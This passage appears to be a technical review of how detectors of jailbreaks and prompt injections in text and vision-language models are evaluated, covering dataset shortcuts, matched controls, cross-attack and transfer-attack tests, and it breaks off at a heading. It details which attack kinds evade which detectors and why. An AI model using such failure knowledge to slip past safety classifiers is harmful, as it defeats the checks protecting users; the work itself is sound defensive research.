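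A detector's ability to recognise which dataset a prompt came from can't explain the whole gap. Half of the Jayavibhav prompts are attacks, so knowing a prompt's source doesn't reveal its label, yet this dataset had the largest drop. The average gap in accuracy across five mixed datasets was 12.5 points. Datasets also differ in the attacks they contain, and probably in where their creators drew the line between an attack and a harmless prompt.

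Pooling the scores may also make the drop in AUROC look larger. A different classifier scores each left-out dataset, and a score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. An operator would face a similar problem, though, because the detector must handle real traffic from many sources at once.

The test can also be too lenient. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, so leaving out only one still lets the probe train on similar requests. When Fomin left out both, the share of these requests that the probe caught fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Evaluators should therefore leave out closely related datasets together and check for prompts that appear in more than one dataset. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets, all of them harmless, and expected the gap to widen if the duplicates were removed.

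A detector that loses accuracy in this test may still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama probe with the text version of Llama Guard 3 at the same false-positive rate of 3.0%, using only the probe's scores on left-out datasets. The probe caught 60.4% of the injections hidden in material such as emails and code, and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. Llama Guard did much better on direct harmful requests, catching 97.4% compared with the probe's 63.9%.

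The underlying model matters too. The attacks in the InjecAgent dataset hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. When that dataset was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

### Finding features that depend on one dataset

Fomin tested how easy the datasets are to recognise by training another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder translates activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

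Fomin then looked for features whose influence on the probe depended on a single dataset. The probe multiplies each feature by a coefficient, which sets how strongly the feature pushes the score towards "attack". Let $w_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its coefficient after training without dataset $D_i$. The coefficient retention of the feature is

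$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 when the probe is trained on all the datasets. The coefficient is 1.9 without dataset A, 1.7 without B, and 0.06 without C. Dividing each by 2.0 gives 0.95, 0.85 and 0.03. The retention is the smallest of these ratios, 0.03. The probe relies on this feature almost entirely because of dataset C.

Fomin found a real feature whose retention fell to 0.03 when Jayavibhav was left out of training. The feature was active more often on attacks than on harmless prompts, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have made it look trustworthy. Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. They made up 14 of the 50 most influential features on Llama (28%) and 44% of those on Gemma. The proportion depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff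 of 0.7.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. Mosscap supplied nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the collection, so a feature that correctly recognises such attempts could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is removed. Mosscap also accounted for more of the supposed shortcuts than any other dataset. Removing all 14 features from the Llama probe changed the probe's AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

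Standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources didn't close the gap either. Fomin tried seven and measured the change in average leave-one-dataset-out accuracy. Training the probe to hide which dataset a prompt came from added 0.4 points. Setting the shortcut features to zero added 0.7 points on Gemma. Three ways of reweighting the training examples lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points, and balancing the classes made almost no difference.

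The seventh method removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Some of the information that identifies the dataset also seems to help identify attacks, so removing it makes detection worse. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so a better version might exist, but for now evaluators have more control over the data than over what a classifier learns from it.

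### Shortcuts that images add

There appears to be no published leave-one-dataset-out test of detectors for image-text jailbreaks or injections. The closest counterpart is a study of harmful memes, *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, in which Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one of four datasets and tested them on the other three. They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, and put chance at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

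ProCap, an existing meme detector, scored 80.8 on memes about COVID-19 after training on such memes, but between 41.4 and 49.8 on the other three datasets. A fine-tuned VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 91.6 on the dataset it was trained on to an average of 59.6 on the others. The same model showed no drop after training on Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset, but it scored only 62.1 on that dataset. Training on one dataset and testing on others is a harder test than training on many and leaving one out, and the four datasets may define harm differently. The results still point in the same direction as Fomin's.

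*OmniGuard* (2025) offers some evidence to the contrary. It trained a guard model on three of four kinds of input (text, images, video and audio), tested it on the fourth, and found strong transfer overall. But some of the audio data was spoken versions of a text dataset, so the training and test data may have shared content even when they differed in format.

Images give a classifier many more ways to recognise a dataset. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large, varied image collections a picture came from. It was right for 84.7% of new pictures, where guessing would give 33%. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes classifiers that were given only a small, seemingly blank patch from the background of each picture. They still identified the object category at better than chance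 on every dataset tested.

File format and size often give the answer away. The best evidence comes from detectors of AI-generated images, whose datasets also combine two classes from different sources. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) notes that in some of these datasets, every real image is a compressed JPEG and every generated one is in a lossless format. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that detectors trained on one such dataset, GenImage, learned to use compression and image size. Removing these differences raised the performance of two detectors on images from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points.

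A format shortcut can also distort a robustness test. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that heavy compression seemed to improve one detector's AUROC on GenImage, an implausible result for a method that looks for subtle traces. Correcting the format difference changed this trend but not the ranking of results across image generators, so an evaluator who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem. For BigGAN, compression still raised the AUROC from 0.879 to 0.979 after the correction, because its enlarged low-resolution pictures react differently to compression.

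In safety tests, rendering style and layout probably also reveal the label. A detector could separate much of MM-SafetyBench from GQA just by telling generated pictures from photographs. A detector trained on FigStep might learn to treat typed text on a plain background as an attack, and then flag a photographed recipe or a lecture slide.

The text beside an image can give the answer away too. *VLSBench* (2024) identified what it calls visual leakage, in which the written question repeats the harmful content of the picture. A detector can then ignore the picture and still get the label right, so a good score doesn't show that it can interpret images.

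Evaluators can look for these shortcuts before testing any detector by training a simple classifier to separate attacks from harmless inputs using only the file size and dimensions, a patch of background, or the text without the image. If the classifier does much better than chance, the data contain a cue that the detector could also use. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) does this more systematically. It reduces each picture to one kind of information, such as a map of distances without texture, and retrains the classifier on that. The classifier's accuracy shows how much that information reveals about the source. Some cues are legitimate. For example, text alone should predict the label when the user has typed an openly harmful request.

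### Matched controls

The best way to remove a shortcut is to give each attack a matched control, a harmless input that resembles it in everything except the attack. Both should come from the same image source and go through the same processing. The right control depends on the attack:

| Attack | Matched control | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|---|
| A photo with a perturbation | The same photo without it, plus a copy with random noise of the same strength | Subject, file format and the mere fact of alteration |
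| A forbidden request written as an image | A harmless request in the same font, colours and layout | The presence of typed text |
| A generated picture with a harmful question | A harmless picture from the same generator, with a question of similar length and style | Rendering style and wording |
| A pop-up with an injected instruction | An ordinary pop-up of the same size in the same place | The presence of a pop-up |

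*FeatureLens* (2025) used a simple form of the first control. Its test of image jailbreaks paired 500 clean photographs with perturbed versions of them at each of four strengths. Accuracy was 86.8% for the weakest perturbations and 98.2% for those without a size limit. Because both classes showed the same subjects, the detector could not have used subject matter to tell them apart. However, the researchers split the images into training and test sets at random, which can put a clean photograph in one set and its perturbed version in the other. Keeping each pair in the same set is safer because the detector is then tested only on new photographs.

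Saha and colleagues applied the same idea to images with text. Each pair in their dataset, MuPHI, consists of two copies of a generated picture, one with a caption that makes the combination harmful and one with a caption that does not. They counted how often a model labelled both versions correctly. A detector that flags everything scores zero, and random guessing gives 25%. Without further training, none of the general-purpose VLMs they tested scored above 35% on 457 pairs.

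Even carefully paired captions can give the answer away. MuPHI's harmful captions came from an earlier dataset, while a VLM wrote the harmless ones, so a trained detector might learn to recognise that model's wording. This could be one reason detectors trained on MuPHI scored about 90 on it and far lower elsewhere, though Saha and colleagues did not test that explanation. Having the same person or model write both captions would reduce the risk.

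Processing can itself introduce a shortcut. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied training sets in which each fake is a reconstruction of a real photo, with the same content, size and format. Detectors trained on these pairs learned the traces of the reconstruction method used. One method led to better detection of images from diffusion models, and another to better detection of images from an older type of generator. Evaluators should therefore make their attacks and controls with several tools.

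Marking everything from an "unsafe" dataset as an attack will mislabel some harmless items, so annotators should judge each image, each text and the two together. *ShieldCLIP* (2026) follows this principle in its training data, separating safe text with an unsafe image from unsafe text with a safe image.

### Unusual but harmless inputs

Matched controls resemble the attacks, but real users also send harmless inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. A test without such inputs can't show whether a detector responds to malice or just to novelty. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* added harmless images and questions from unfamiliar fields, including medical scans, to a test of JailDAM. JailDAM's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706 and its precision from 0.949 to 0.569, while the share of attacks it caught hardly changed. AUROC doesn't depend on what fraction of the test inputs are attacks,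 so a change in that fraction can't explain its fall. The paper also proposes a detector designed to separate malice from novelty.

The unfamiliar inputs should also target the way the detector works. JailGuard, for example, rotates some of its copies of a picture. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, rotation often changed the answer to a harmless question and caused many false alarms. A test with only well-framed photographs would probably have missed this.

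For text, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences reacted to the position of text in a prompt, particular words and certain topics, even when the content was harmless. Useful test inputs therefore include an article about prompt injection, a security warning on a web page, and a form that tells the user to click a button. An evaluator can also render each one as an image.

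The difficult harmless examples in a test set should come from sources that the detector's developers did not use. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests text detectors, found that training on such examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the benchmark's own curated examples but left most of the false alarms on examples from outside sources. Even with thresholds chosen to minimize false alarms while maintaining a high F1, every type of detector flagged more than 10% of the difficult harmless examples from outside sources.

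### Harm that arises only from the combination

Some inputs are harmful only when the image and the text appear together. A picture of a rooftop and a remark about wondering what falling feels like are each harmless alone, but together they may suggest that someone is thinking of suicide. These cases test whether a detector combines the image and the text, because neither gives away the label by itself.

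*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such cases, with 8,187 image-text pairs in 15 categories of harm. Three annotators rated the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content deals with a harmful subject without malicious intent, such as a history lesson about a massacre. The ratings for image, text and pair can combine in 27 ways, of which 17 occurred. For instance, no safe pair contained an unsafe text.

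To build the pairs, the researchers had a model suggest scenes for each category and level of harm, and retrieved real photographs of them. They used each photograph only once, so a model could not learn to associate a particular picture with a label. They then generated a question to fit each photograph and its intended ratings, and later replaced the intended ratings with human ones.

The researchers tested 17 VLMs on classifying the pairs. Accuracy was around 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when the image and the text were each safe and the pair was unsafe. Guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so some models did worse than chance on these pairs. In 34% of the errors analyzed, the model had rated both the image and the text correctly when given each separately, so better image recognition alone would not fix those errors.

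The models also tended to treat a pair as unsafe whenever one part of it was, even if the combination was safe or borderline. This shortcut works on most older benchmarks. For MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and MSTS, the published accuracy and F1 scores are consistent with each other only if every test item is unsafe, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100% on all three.

The VLM GLM-4.1V had the highest accuracy on MM-SafetyBench (95.7%) and MSTS (99.5%) but the lowest on VLSU (40.8%). About a third of VLSU's pairs are unsafe, with borderline pairs counted as safe for this comparison, so always answering "unsafe" would have given an accuracy of about 33%. The best F1 on VLSU was 74.6%, compared with 91% for individual human annotators.

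Palaskar and colleagues tested general-purpose VLMs with written instructions, not guard models, which might do better after training on similar cases. Saha and colleagues object that most of the individual images and texts in VLSU are rated borderline, so relatively few pairs combine two clearly harmless parts. And because a model wrote each question to fit a particular level of harm, the wording may contain clues that a detector could learn from. Anyone who trains a detector on part of VLSU should first check how well the text alone predicts the pair's rating, especially when annotators rated the text safe.

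## Testing on kinds of attack the detector never saw

A cross-attack test leaves every example of one kind of attack out of training, then tests the detector on that kind. Leaving out one dataset may not achieve this, because other datasets may contain the same kind of attack. Operators need the cross-attack test because people will keep inventing attacks after the detector's training ends, and a score on familiar attacks is a poor guide to how the detector will handle new ones.

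### Grouping attacks by mechanism

The evaluator first groups the available attacks by mechanism, meaning what the attacker changes and how they choose the change. One group might contain small pixel perturbations found with gradients, and another might contain typographic attacks, in which the image shows a request or instruction in legible text. The evaluator trains the detector and sets any threshold using only some of the groups, then tests it on the rest and scores each attack separately. Repeating the test with other groups left out shows how much the result depends on which groups were excluded.

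The test set should exclude attacks that closely resemble those used in training. PGD, the standard gradient attack on image classifiers, changes pixel values in small steps within a fixed limit. MI-FGSM has the same goal and limit but adds momentum, so each step also depends on earlier ones. A detector that recognises the traces of PGD will probably catch MI-FGSM too, so testing it on MI-FGSM is a poor way to learn how it would handle other kinds of attack.

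Typographic attacks, which put written words in the image, are a much harder test for a detector trained on PGD, a gradient attack. Gradient attacks often depend on precise pixel values, so a slight blur can change the model's output, and a detector can look for that change. Written words usually stay legible after a slight blur, so the model can still read them and its output may not change.

Results in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* mostly support grouping attacks by mechanism. On LLaVA, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.993 on VAJM and 0.931 on UMK, which both perturb pixels, but only 0.453 on MML, which disguises the request instead. MirrorCheck is a counterexample, with 0.933 on VAJM but 0.372 on UMK, perhaps because UMK also adds optimised text to the prompt. Testing several attacks from each group is therefore worthwhile.

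### A detector built from response profiles

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector on PGD and tested it on four other attacks. The detector protects CLIP-style models, which measure how well a text fits a picture but don't write answers. Many VLMs use such a model as their visual encoder.

The detector compares each image with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. Let $z(x)$ be the embedding of image $x$, and let $Z$ be a matrix with the embedding of one prompt in each row, all scaled to length 1. The response profile is the list of 70 cosine similarities

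$$s(x) = Z\,z(x)$$

A perturbation that makes the model mistake a ship for a frog may also disturb its similarity to many other prompts. The detector summarises the profile in 43 features, and a small neural network turns them into a score:

| Features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 30 | The total, average, spread and maximum of the similarities in each category, and how strongly one category dominates |
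| Related prompts | 8 | Whether prompts with similar meanings have similar scores, and how much the profile changes when the detector smooths out differences between them |
| Clean reference | 2 | How far the two strongest categories deviate from their usual values on clean images |
| Stability | 2 | How much the embedding and the profile change when the detector slightly shifts, blurs or recolours the image |
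| Embedding length | 1 | Always 1 as the paper defines it, so it carries no information |

With $A$ as the set of slight alterations, the second stability feature is the average change in the profile:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\lVert s(x)-s(a(x))\rVert$$

The stability features contributed the most after the category features. On PGD, the category features alone caught 74.10% of attacked images at a false-positive rate of 5%. Adding the stability features raised this to 88.25%, and using all the features raised it to 92.85%. This comparison covers only the attack in the training data, so it doesn't show which features help with new attacks.

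The table below gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with the model ViT-B/16. The last column gives the results for a baseline that uses only the model's confidence in its top answer and needs no attack examples.

| Attack | Difference from PGD | Trained on this attack | Trained on PGD | Confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 0.9887 | 0.9887 | 0.8995 |
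| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 0.9858 | 0.9507 | 0.9259 |
| AutoAttack | Combines several automated attacks | 0.9901 | 0.9784 | 0.9437 |
| Flow | Moves pixels instead of changing their values | 0.9991 | 0.9660 | 0.9404 |
| CW | Penalises large changes instead of capping them | 0.9959 | 0.9035 | 0.7039 |

Training on PGD instead of CW lowered the detector's AUROC on CW by 0.092, the largest drop. The detector still did much better on CW than the confidence baseline. Across three datasets and three models, its AUROC on unseen attacks ranged from 0.9013 to 0.9981.

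The detector did not consistently beat the baseline, though. On Tiny-ImageNet with the ViT-B/32 model, confidence alone did better on three of the four unseen attacks, including CW, where it scored 0.9950 and the detector scored 0.9150. Without such a baseline, an evaluator can't tell whether the detector has learned something that transfers or the new attacks are easy to spot.

All five attacks also use full access to the model to change its scores for class descriptions such as "a photo of a ship". Flow differs most from the others because it warps the image, but none is typographic. The results are good evidence that the detector transfers between ways of optimising an image, but they don't show how it would respond to a picture of a written instruction.

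Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested the detector against attacks that took it into account. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.824 for PGD, 0.786 for CW and 0.769 for Flow. The AUROC for ordinary PGD was 0.9887 in a separate experiment, but the attacker's knowledge of the detector may not account for the whole difference. The test with detector-aware attacks also used another version of the model, ViT-B/16-quickgelu, and generated new attacks for each detector. The paper doesn't explain how the attacks used the detector or what the attacker knew about it. It also doesn't give a result for ordinary PGD under the same conditions, which would show how much of the difference came from the attacker's knowledge.

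The experiment is more useful for comparing detectors, since all of them were tested with the same model, data splits and attack settings. On PGD, the best of four detectors that measure distances or densities in the embedding space reached 0.741, so response profiles still scored higher. But the comparison is fair only if the attacks were adapted equally well to each detector, which is hard to judge without a description of the attacks.

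### An average can hide a complete failure

Other detectors use no attacks in training, so every attack is new to them. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks* presents one such method, called Learning to Detect, which works in two stages. The first stage trains a linear classifier on the activations in each layer of the VLM to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe. The training data is 100 pairs of safe and openly unsafe requests, with matching generated images. The method keeps the layers where the classifier is at least 90% accurate and collects their estimates in a vector $S$.

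The second stage is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The researchers trained it on vectors from 320 safe inputs, so it should reconstruct similar vectors well and unusual ones badly. With $\hat S$ as the reconstruction, the detector's score is

$$\delta = \lVert \hat S - S\rVert^2$$

This can work on jailbreaks because traces of the unsafe request seem to remain in the VLM's middle layers even when it complies. On average, the classifiers' unsafety scores for attacked inputs fell between those for safe requests and those for openly unsafe ones.

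The researchers compared Learning to Detect with other detectors on five attacks. MML, JOOD and HADES mainly manipulate the content of the image or the text, while VAJM and UMK rely on perturbations. The 400 harmless test inputs came from SEED-Bench, a benchmark of visual questions, and not from GQA, which supplied the safe training questions. These are the AUROCs on LLaVA:

| Detector | MML | JOOD | HADES | VAJM | UMK | Mean | Minimum |
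|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCheck | 0.5113 | 0.4993 | 0.4420 | 0.9325 | 0.3723 | 0.5515 | 0.3723 |
| JailGuard | 0.6159 | 0.7919 | 0.7813 | 0.7234 | 0.7335 | 0.7292 | 0.6159 |
| GradSafe | 1.0000 | 0.8584 | 0.9690 | 0.7680 | 0.0563 | 0.7303 | 0.0563 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.4527 | 0.9577 | 0.9975 | 0.9932 | 0.9312 | 0.8665 | 0.4527 |
| Learning to Detect | 1.0000 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |

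GradSafe compares the gradients an input produces inside the VLM with those of a few reference prompts. Its mean score across attacks is almost identical to JailGuard's, but the two would behave very differently in use, because JailGuard was mediocre on every attack, while GradSafe separated MML perfectly from the harmless inputs and failed completely on UMK.

It is unclear which version of GradSafe produced these numbers, because they appear in the paper under both the original version and GradSafe-Adapt, which was adapted with labelled chat data. The two versions have different results on the other VLMs, so the match on LLaVA is probably a copying error. The companion paper, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, reports 0.0349 for the original version on UMK with different harmless inputs. The failure therefore seems real for the original version,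 but there is only weak evidence that it persists after adaptation.

An AUROC of 0.0563 means the detector scores the harmless input higher than the attack in about 94% of pairs. This is far worse than guessing, although the companion paper calls its similar result "near-random". To catch many UMK attacks, the threshold would have to be so low that the detector also flagged nearly all harmless inputs.

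Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on UMK to 0.9437 but lower it on MML to zero, and the mean would fall to 0.2697. A detector that flags both unusually high and unusually low scores might catch both attacks. But an evaluator who makes that change after seeing the UMK result has used UMK to design the detector, and needs a different attack to test it. Whether reversing the score helps on UMK also depends on the VLM. On Qwen2.5-VL, GradSafe reached an AUROC of 0.9660 on UMK without the reversal.

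The mean is misleading here because it treats the five attacks as equally common. If attack $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all attacks and the harmless inputs stay the same, the AUROC for the mixture is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mix}} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{AUROC}_i$$

GradSafe's result is 0.7303 when the five attacks have equal shares. If UMK makes up 80% of attacks and the other four 5% each, it falls to about 0.22. Real attackers may well shift the mixture this way, since they benefit from repeating what works. The minimum is the result if they all used whichever of the tested attacks the detector handles worst.

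Adding attacks to an evaluation can lower a detector's minimum score but never raise it, so a detector tested on twenty attacks may look worse than one tested on three just because its test was more thorough. Comparing minimums is fair only when the detectors were tested on the same attacks, as they were here.

### Comparing an input with malicious examples too

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* proposes giving detectors both harmless and malicious examples and checking which group a new input is closer to, so that they don't mistake unfamiliar inputs for malicious ones.

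Representational Contrastive Scoring first looks for a layer of the VLM where the activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well, using 100 pairs of nearly identical prompts in which only one is harmful. On LLaVA, it selected layers 14 to 16 of 32. A small network then reduces the activations at the last input token from 4,096 numbers to a vector $z$ of 256. The network is trained to place examples from the same dataset close together and examples from different datasets far apart, and to separate the centres of the harmless and malicious groups.

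There are two ways to score $z$. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) describes each training dataset $d$ by its mean $\mu_d$ and covariance $\Sigma_d$, which records how far its examples spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far $z$ is from the mean relative to that spread:

$$D_d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu_d)^\top\Sigma_d^{-1}(z-\mu_d)}$$

The score is the distance to the nearest harmless dataset minus the distance to the nearest malicious one:

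$$s_{\text{MCD}}(x)=\min_{d\,\in\,\text{harmless}}D_d(z)\;-\min_{d\,\in\,\text{malicious}}D_d(z)$$

K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) makes no assumption about the shape of the groups. It scales $z$ to length 1 and finds its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the harmless examples and among the malicious ones, with $k$ set to 50:

$$s_{\text{KCD}}(x)=\lVert z-z^{\text{harmless}}_{(k)}\rVert-\lVert z-z^{\text{malicious}}_{(k)}\rVert$$

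A high MCD score means that the input is closer to the malicious examples than to the harmless ones. Suppose most harmless inputs lie within a distance of 8 from the nearest harmless dataset, but a harmless medical scan lies at 20. A detector that uses only harmless data will flag the scan. If the scan is 23 from the nearest malicious dataset, its MCD score is 20 − 23 = −3, so with a threshold of zero it would not be flagged.

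The researchers justify both scores as approximations of the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is among malicious inputs with how probable it is among harmless ones. The approximation is loose. KCD uses the difference between two distances, but under the theory it should use the difference between their logarithms, which can rank inputs differently. An input with distances of 0.20 and 0.10 has a KCD score of 0.10, and one with distances of 1.20 and 1.05 has a higher score of 0.15. The difference between the logarithms depends on the ratio of the distances, which is 2 for the first input and about 1.14 for the second, so it ranks the first higher. Support for these scores therefore has to come from the experiments.

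The main test takes its training and test data from different sources, except for JailbreakV-28K, which appears in both. However, the researchers kept that dataset's FigStep attacks, which are pictures of typed requests, out of training.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | Alpaca (500), OpenAssistant (282) | XSTest (250), FigTxt (300) |
| Harmless images with text | MM-Vet (218) | VizWiz (450) |
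| Malicious text | AdvBench (300), DAN (150) | XSTest (200), FigTxt (350) |
| Malicious images with text | Two other kinds from JailbreakV-28K (550) | Perturbed images (200), FigStep (150) |

This is a demanding test of new sources, but only partly a test of new kinds of attack. Text makes up 550 of the 900 malicious test inputs, and the training data already include harmful text requests. The training data may also include attacks similar to FigStep, because one of the two other kinds from JailbreakV-28K pairs requests with related pictures, some of which probably contain typed words. The perturbed images are the clearest case of a new attack mechanism.

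On LLaVA, the detectors had these results. Those for MCD and KCD are averages over 20 training runs on layer 16.

| Detector | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| JailDAM with malicious examples | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailGuard | 0.778 | 86.0% | 35.3% |
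| GradSafe | 0.754 | 96.9% | 64.9% |

The two JailDAM rows are the most direct evidence for the central idea. Adding a second autoencoder trained on malicious data, and scoring inputs by the difference between the two reconstruction errors, raised JailDAM's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. Much of the remaining advantage of MCD and KCD probably comes from the VLM's activations. Both scores had AUROCs of at least 0.950 even without the network that reduces those activations to 256 numbers.

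These results pool all the test sources, which could hide a failure like GradSafe's on UMK. The formula for mixtures limits how serious a hidden failure could be. FigStep makes up a sixth of the malicious test inputs. Even if MCD had ranked every other attack perfectly, its AUROC on FigStep would have to be at least

$$6\times0.986-5=0.916$$

for the pooled result to reach 0.986. So MCD can't have failed badly on FigStep. The same calculation for HiddenDetect gives 0.406, which means that its respectable pooled score is compatible with a worse-than-chance result on one attack. Publishing the score for each source would make this arithmetic unnecessary.

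The false-positive rates are less encouraging. Using thresholds the researchers chose on data held back from the training sources, MCD flagged about one in seven harmless test inputs on LLaVA. On Qwen2.5-VL, its AUROC was 0.981 on the best layer, but it flagged 24.2% of harmless inputs. The rate also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points on both VLMs. The researchers suspect that 2,000 training examples were too few for the network that reduces the activations.

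### When JailGuard's premise fails

JailGuard doesn't train on attacks, so it can't overfit to familiar ones. It makes altered copies of each input and assumes that the model's answers to them will disagree more if the input is an attack. In the same test, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL was only 0.440. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* examines JailGuard's errors and identifies several ways this assumption fails.

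Some attacks succeed on one altered copy after another, so the VLM's answers are consistently harmful. JailGuard measures disagreement among the answers, and consistently harmful answers get the same low score as consistently harmless ones. Changing the threshold won't fix these serious misses because it can't separate identical scores.

With other attacks, including many of the perturbed images, Qwen2.5-VL refused nearly every copy. Its answers again agreed, so JailGuard raised no alarm, but the attacks did no harm. If an evaluator counts an undetected attack as a miss only when it does harm, these attacks don't count, so JailGuard may look better on a VLM that resists them.

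Harmless inputs can also produce unstable answers, as the rotated VizWiz photographs did, and JailGuard then raises false alarms. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks*, the other tests on Qwen2.5-VL point to the same problem. JailGuard's AUROC on the MML attack was 0.2664, so the model's answers to a harmless question usually disagreed with each other more than its answers to an attack did.

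All this suggests a better way to test a detector based on disagreement. The evaluator can run the VLM on the altered copies, count the harmful answers, and report results separately for attacks that always, sometimes or never succeed. Harmless questions with unstable answers need their own category. A single AUROC mixes these cases, and its value will change with the VLM even if the attacks and the detector stay the same.

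### What a good cross-attack score leaves open

A high score on new attacks doesn't show that a detector can handle new harmless inputs. Learning to Detect repeated its test with the same five attacks but took the harmless inputs from MM-Vet2, a later version of MM-Vet, instead of SEED-Bench. On LLaVA, JailGuard's mean AUROC fell from 0.7292 to 0.4808, while the mean AUROC of the paper's own detector fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9798.

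Although that drop is small, detection changed greatly at strict thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Learning to Detect caught every MML attack on all three VLMs when the harmless data was SEED-Bench. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks*, which used MM-Vet2 instead, it caught none of them on any of the three at the same false-positive rate, even though its AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.96.

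The likely cause is a few harmless MM-Vet2 questions with unusually high reconstruction errors. On LLaVA, these errors reached 0.747, while those for MML ranged only from 0.443 to 0.536. The strict test used only about 100 harmless inputs, so one or two unusual questions were enough to push the threshold above all the MML errors. The result for MML might be less extreme with more harmless data, but it could not be seen from the AUROC alone.

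A cross-attack test also doesn't show what happens when an attacker studies the detector. The attacks here are all fixed, except in the detector-aware experiment by Vashagh and Razavi-Far. Learning to Detect acknowledges that future attacks might deliberately manipulate the activations its method relies on.

The attacks held out of training are already known, and they may have more in common with the training attacks than future ones will. MCD and KCD did well on the held-out attacks in the main test but failed on SafeMTData, a set of conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. Adding 5 to 10 of these conversations to the training data improved performance dramatically, and the detectors remained reliable on the original datasets. Operators can use this method to respond to a new kind of attack with only a few examples, once someone has noticed it. An evaluator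 who does the same has to hold out another kind of attack, because gradual conversations are no longer unseen.

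## Testing with attacks made on other models

A transfer attack is an attack made on one model, the source, and used unchanged on another, the target. Evaluators use transfer attacks because gradient attacks require the model's parameters, which companies don't publish for closed models. Real attackers also lack these parameters, but they can make an image on an open VLM and upload it to a closed product. Making attacks also takes a lot of resources, so teams often reuse published perturbed images, which become transfer attacks when the teams try them on a different VLM.

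If the images do no harm on the target, the evaluator may have chosen a poor source model, or a method whose images work only on the source. The result is easy to misread as evidence that the target or its detector is robust.

Tests on image classifiers show how large this effect can be. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common conditions. The table gives the share of pictures that each model misclassified under attacks made on ResNet-50, all with the same limit on pixel changes. VGG-16 is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, and ViT is a vision transformer.

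| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a single step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, several small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM, which adds momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| GRA, another gradient method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

ViT resists more than nine in ten I-FGSM attacks but only about half of GRA attacks made on the same source model, so an evaluator who used only I-FGSM would overestimate its robustness. An attack's success on the source model is also a poor guide to how well it transfers. I-FGSM fooled the source, ResNet-50, twice as often as FGSM did but transferred less well to both targets.

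### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

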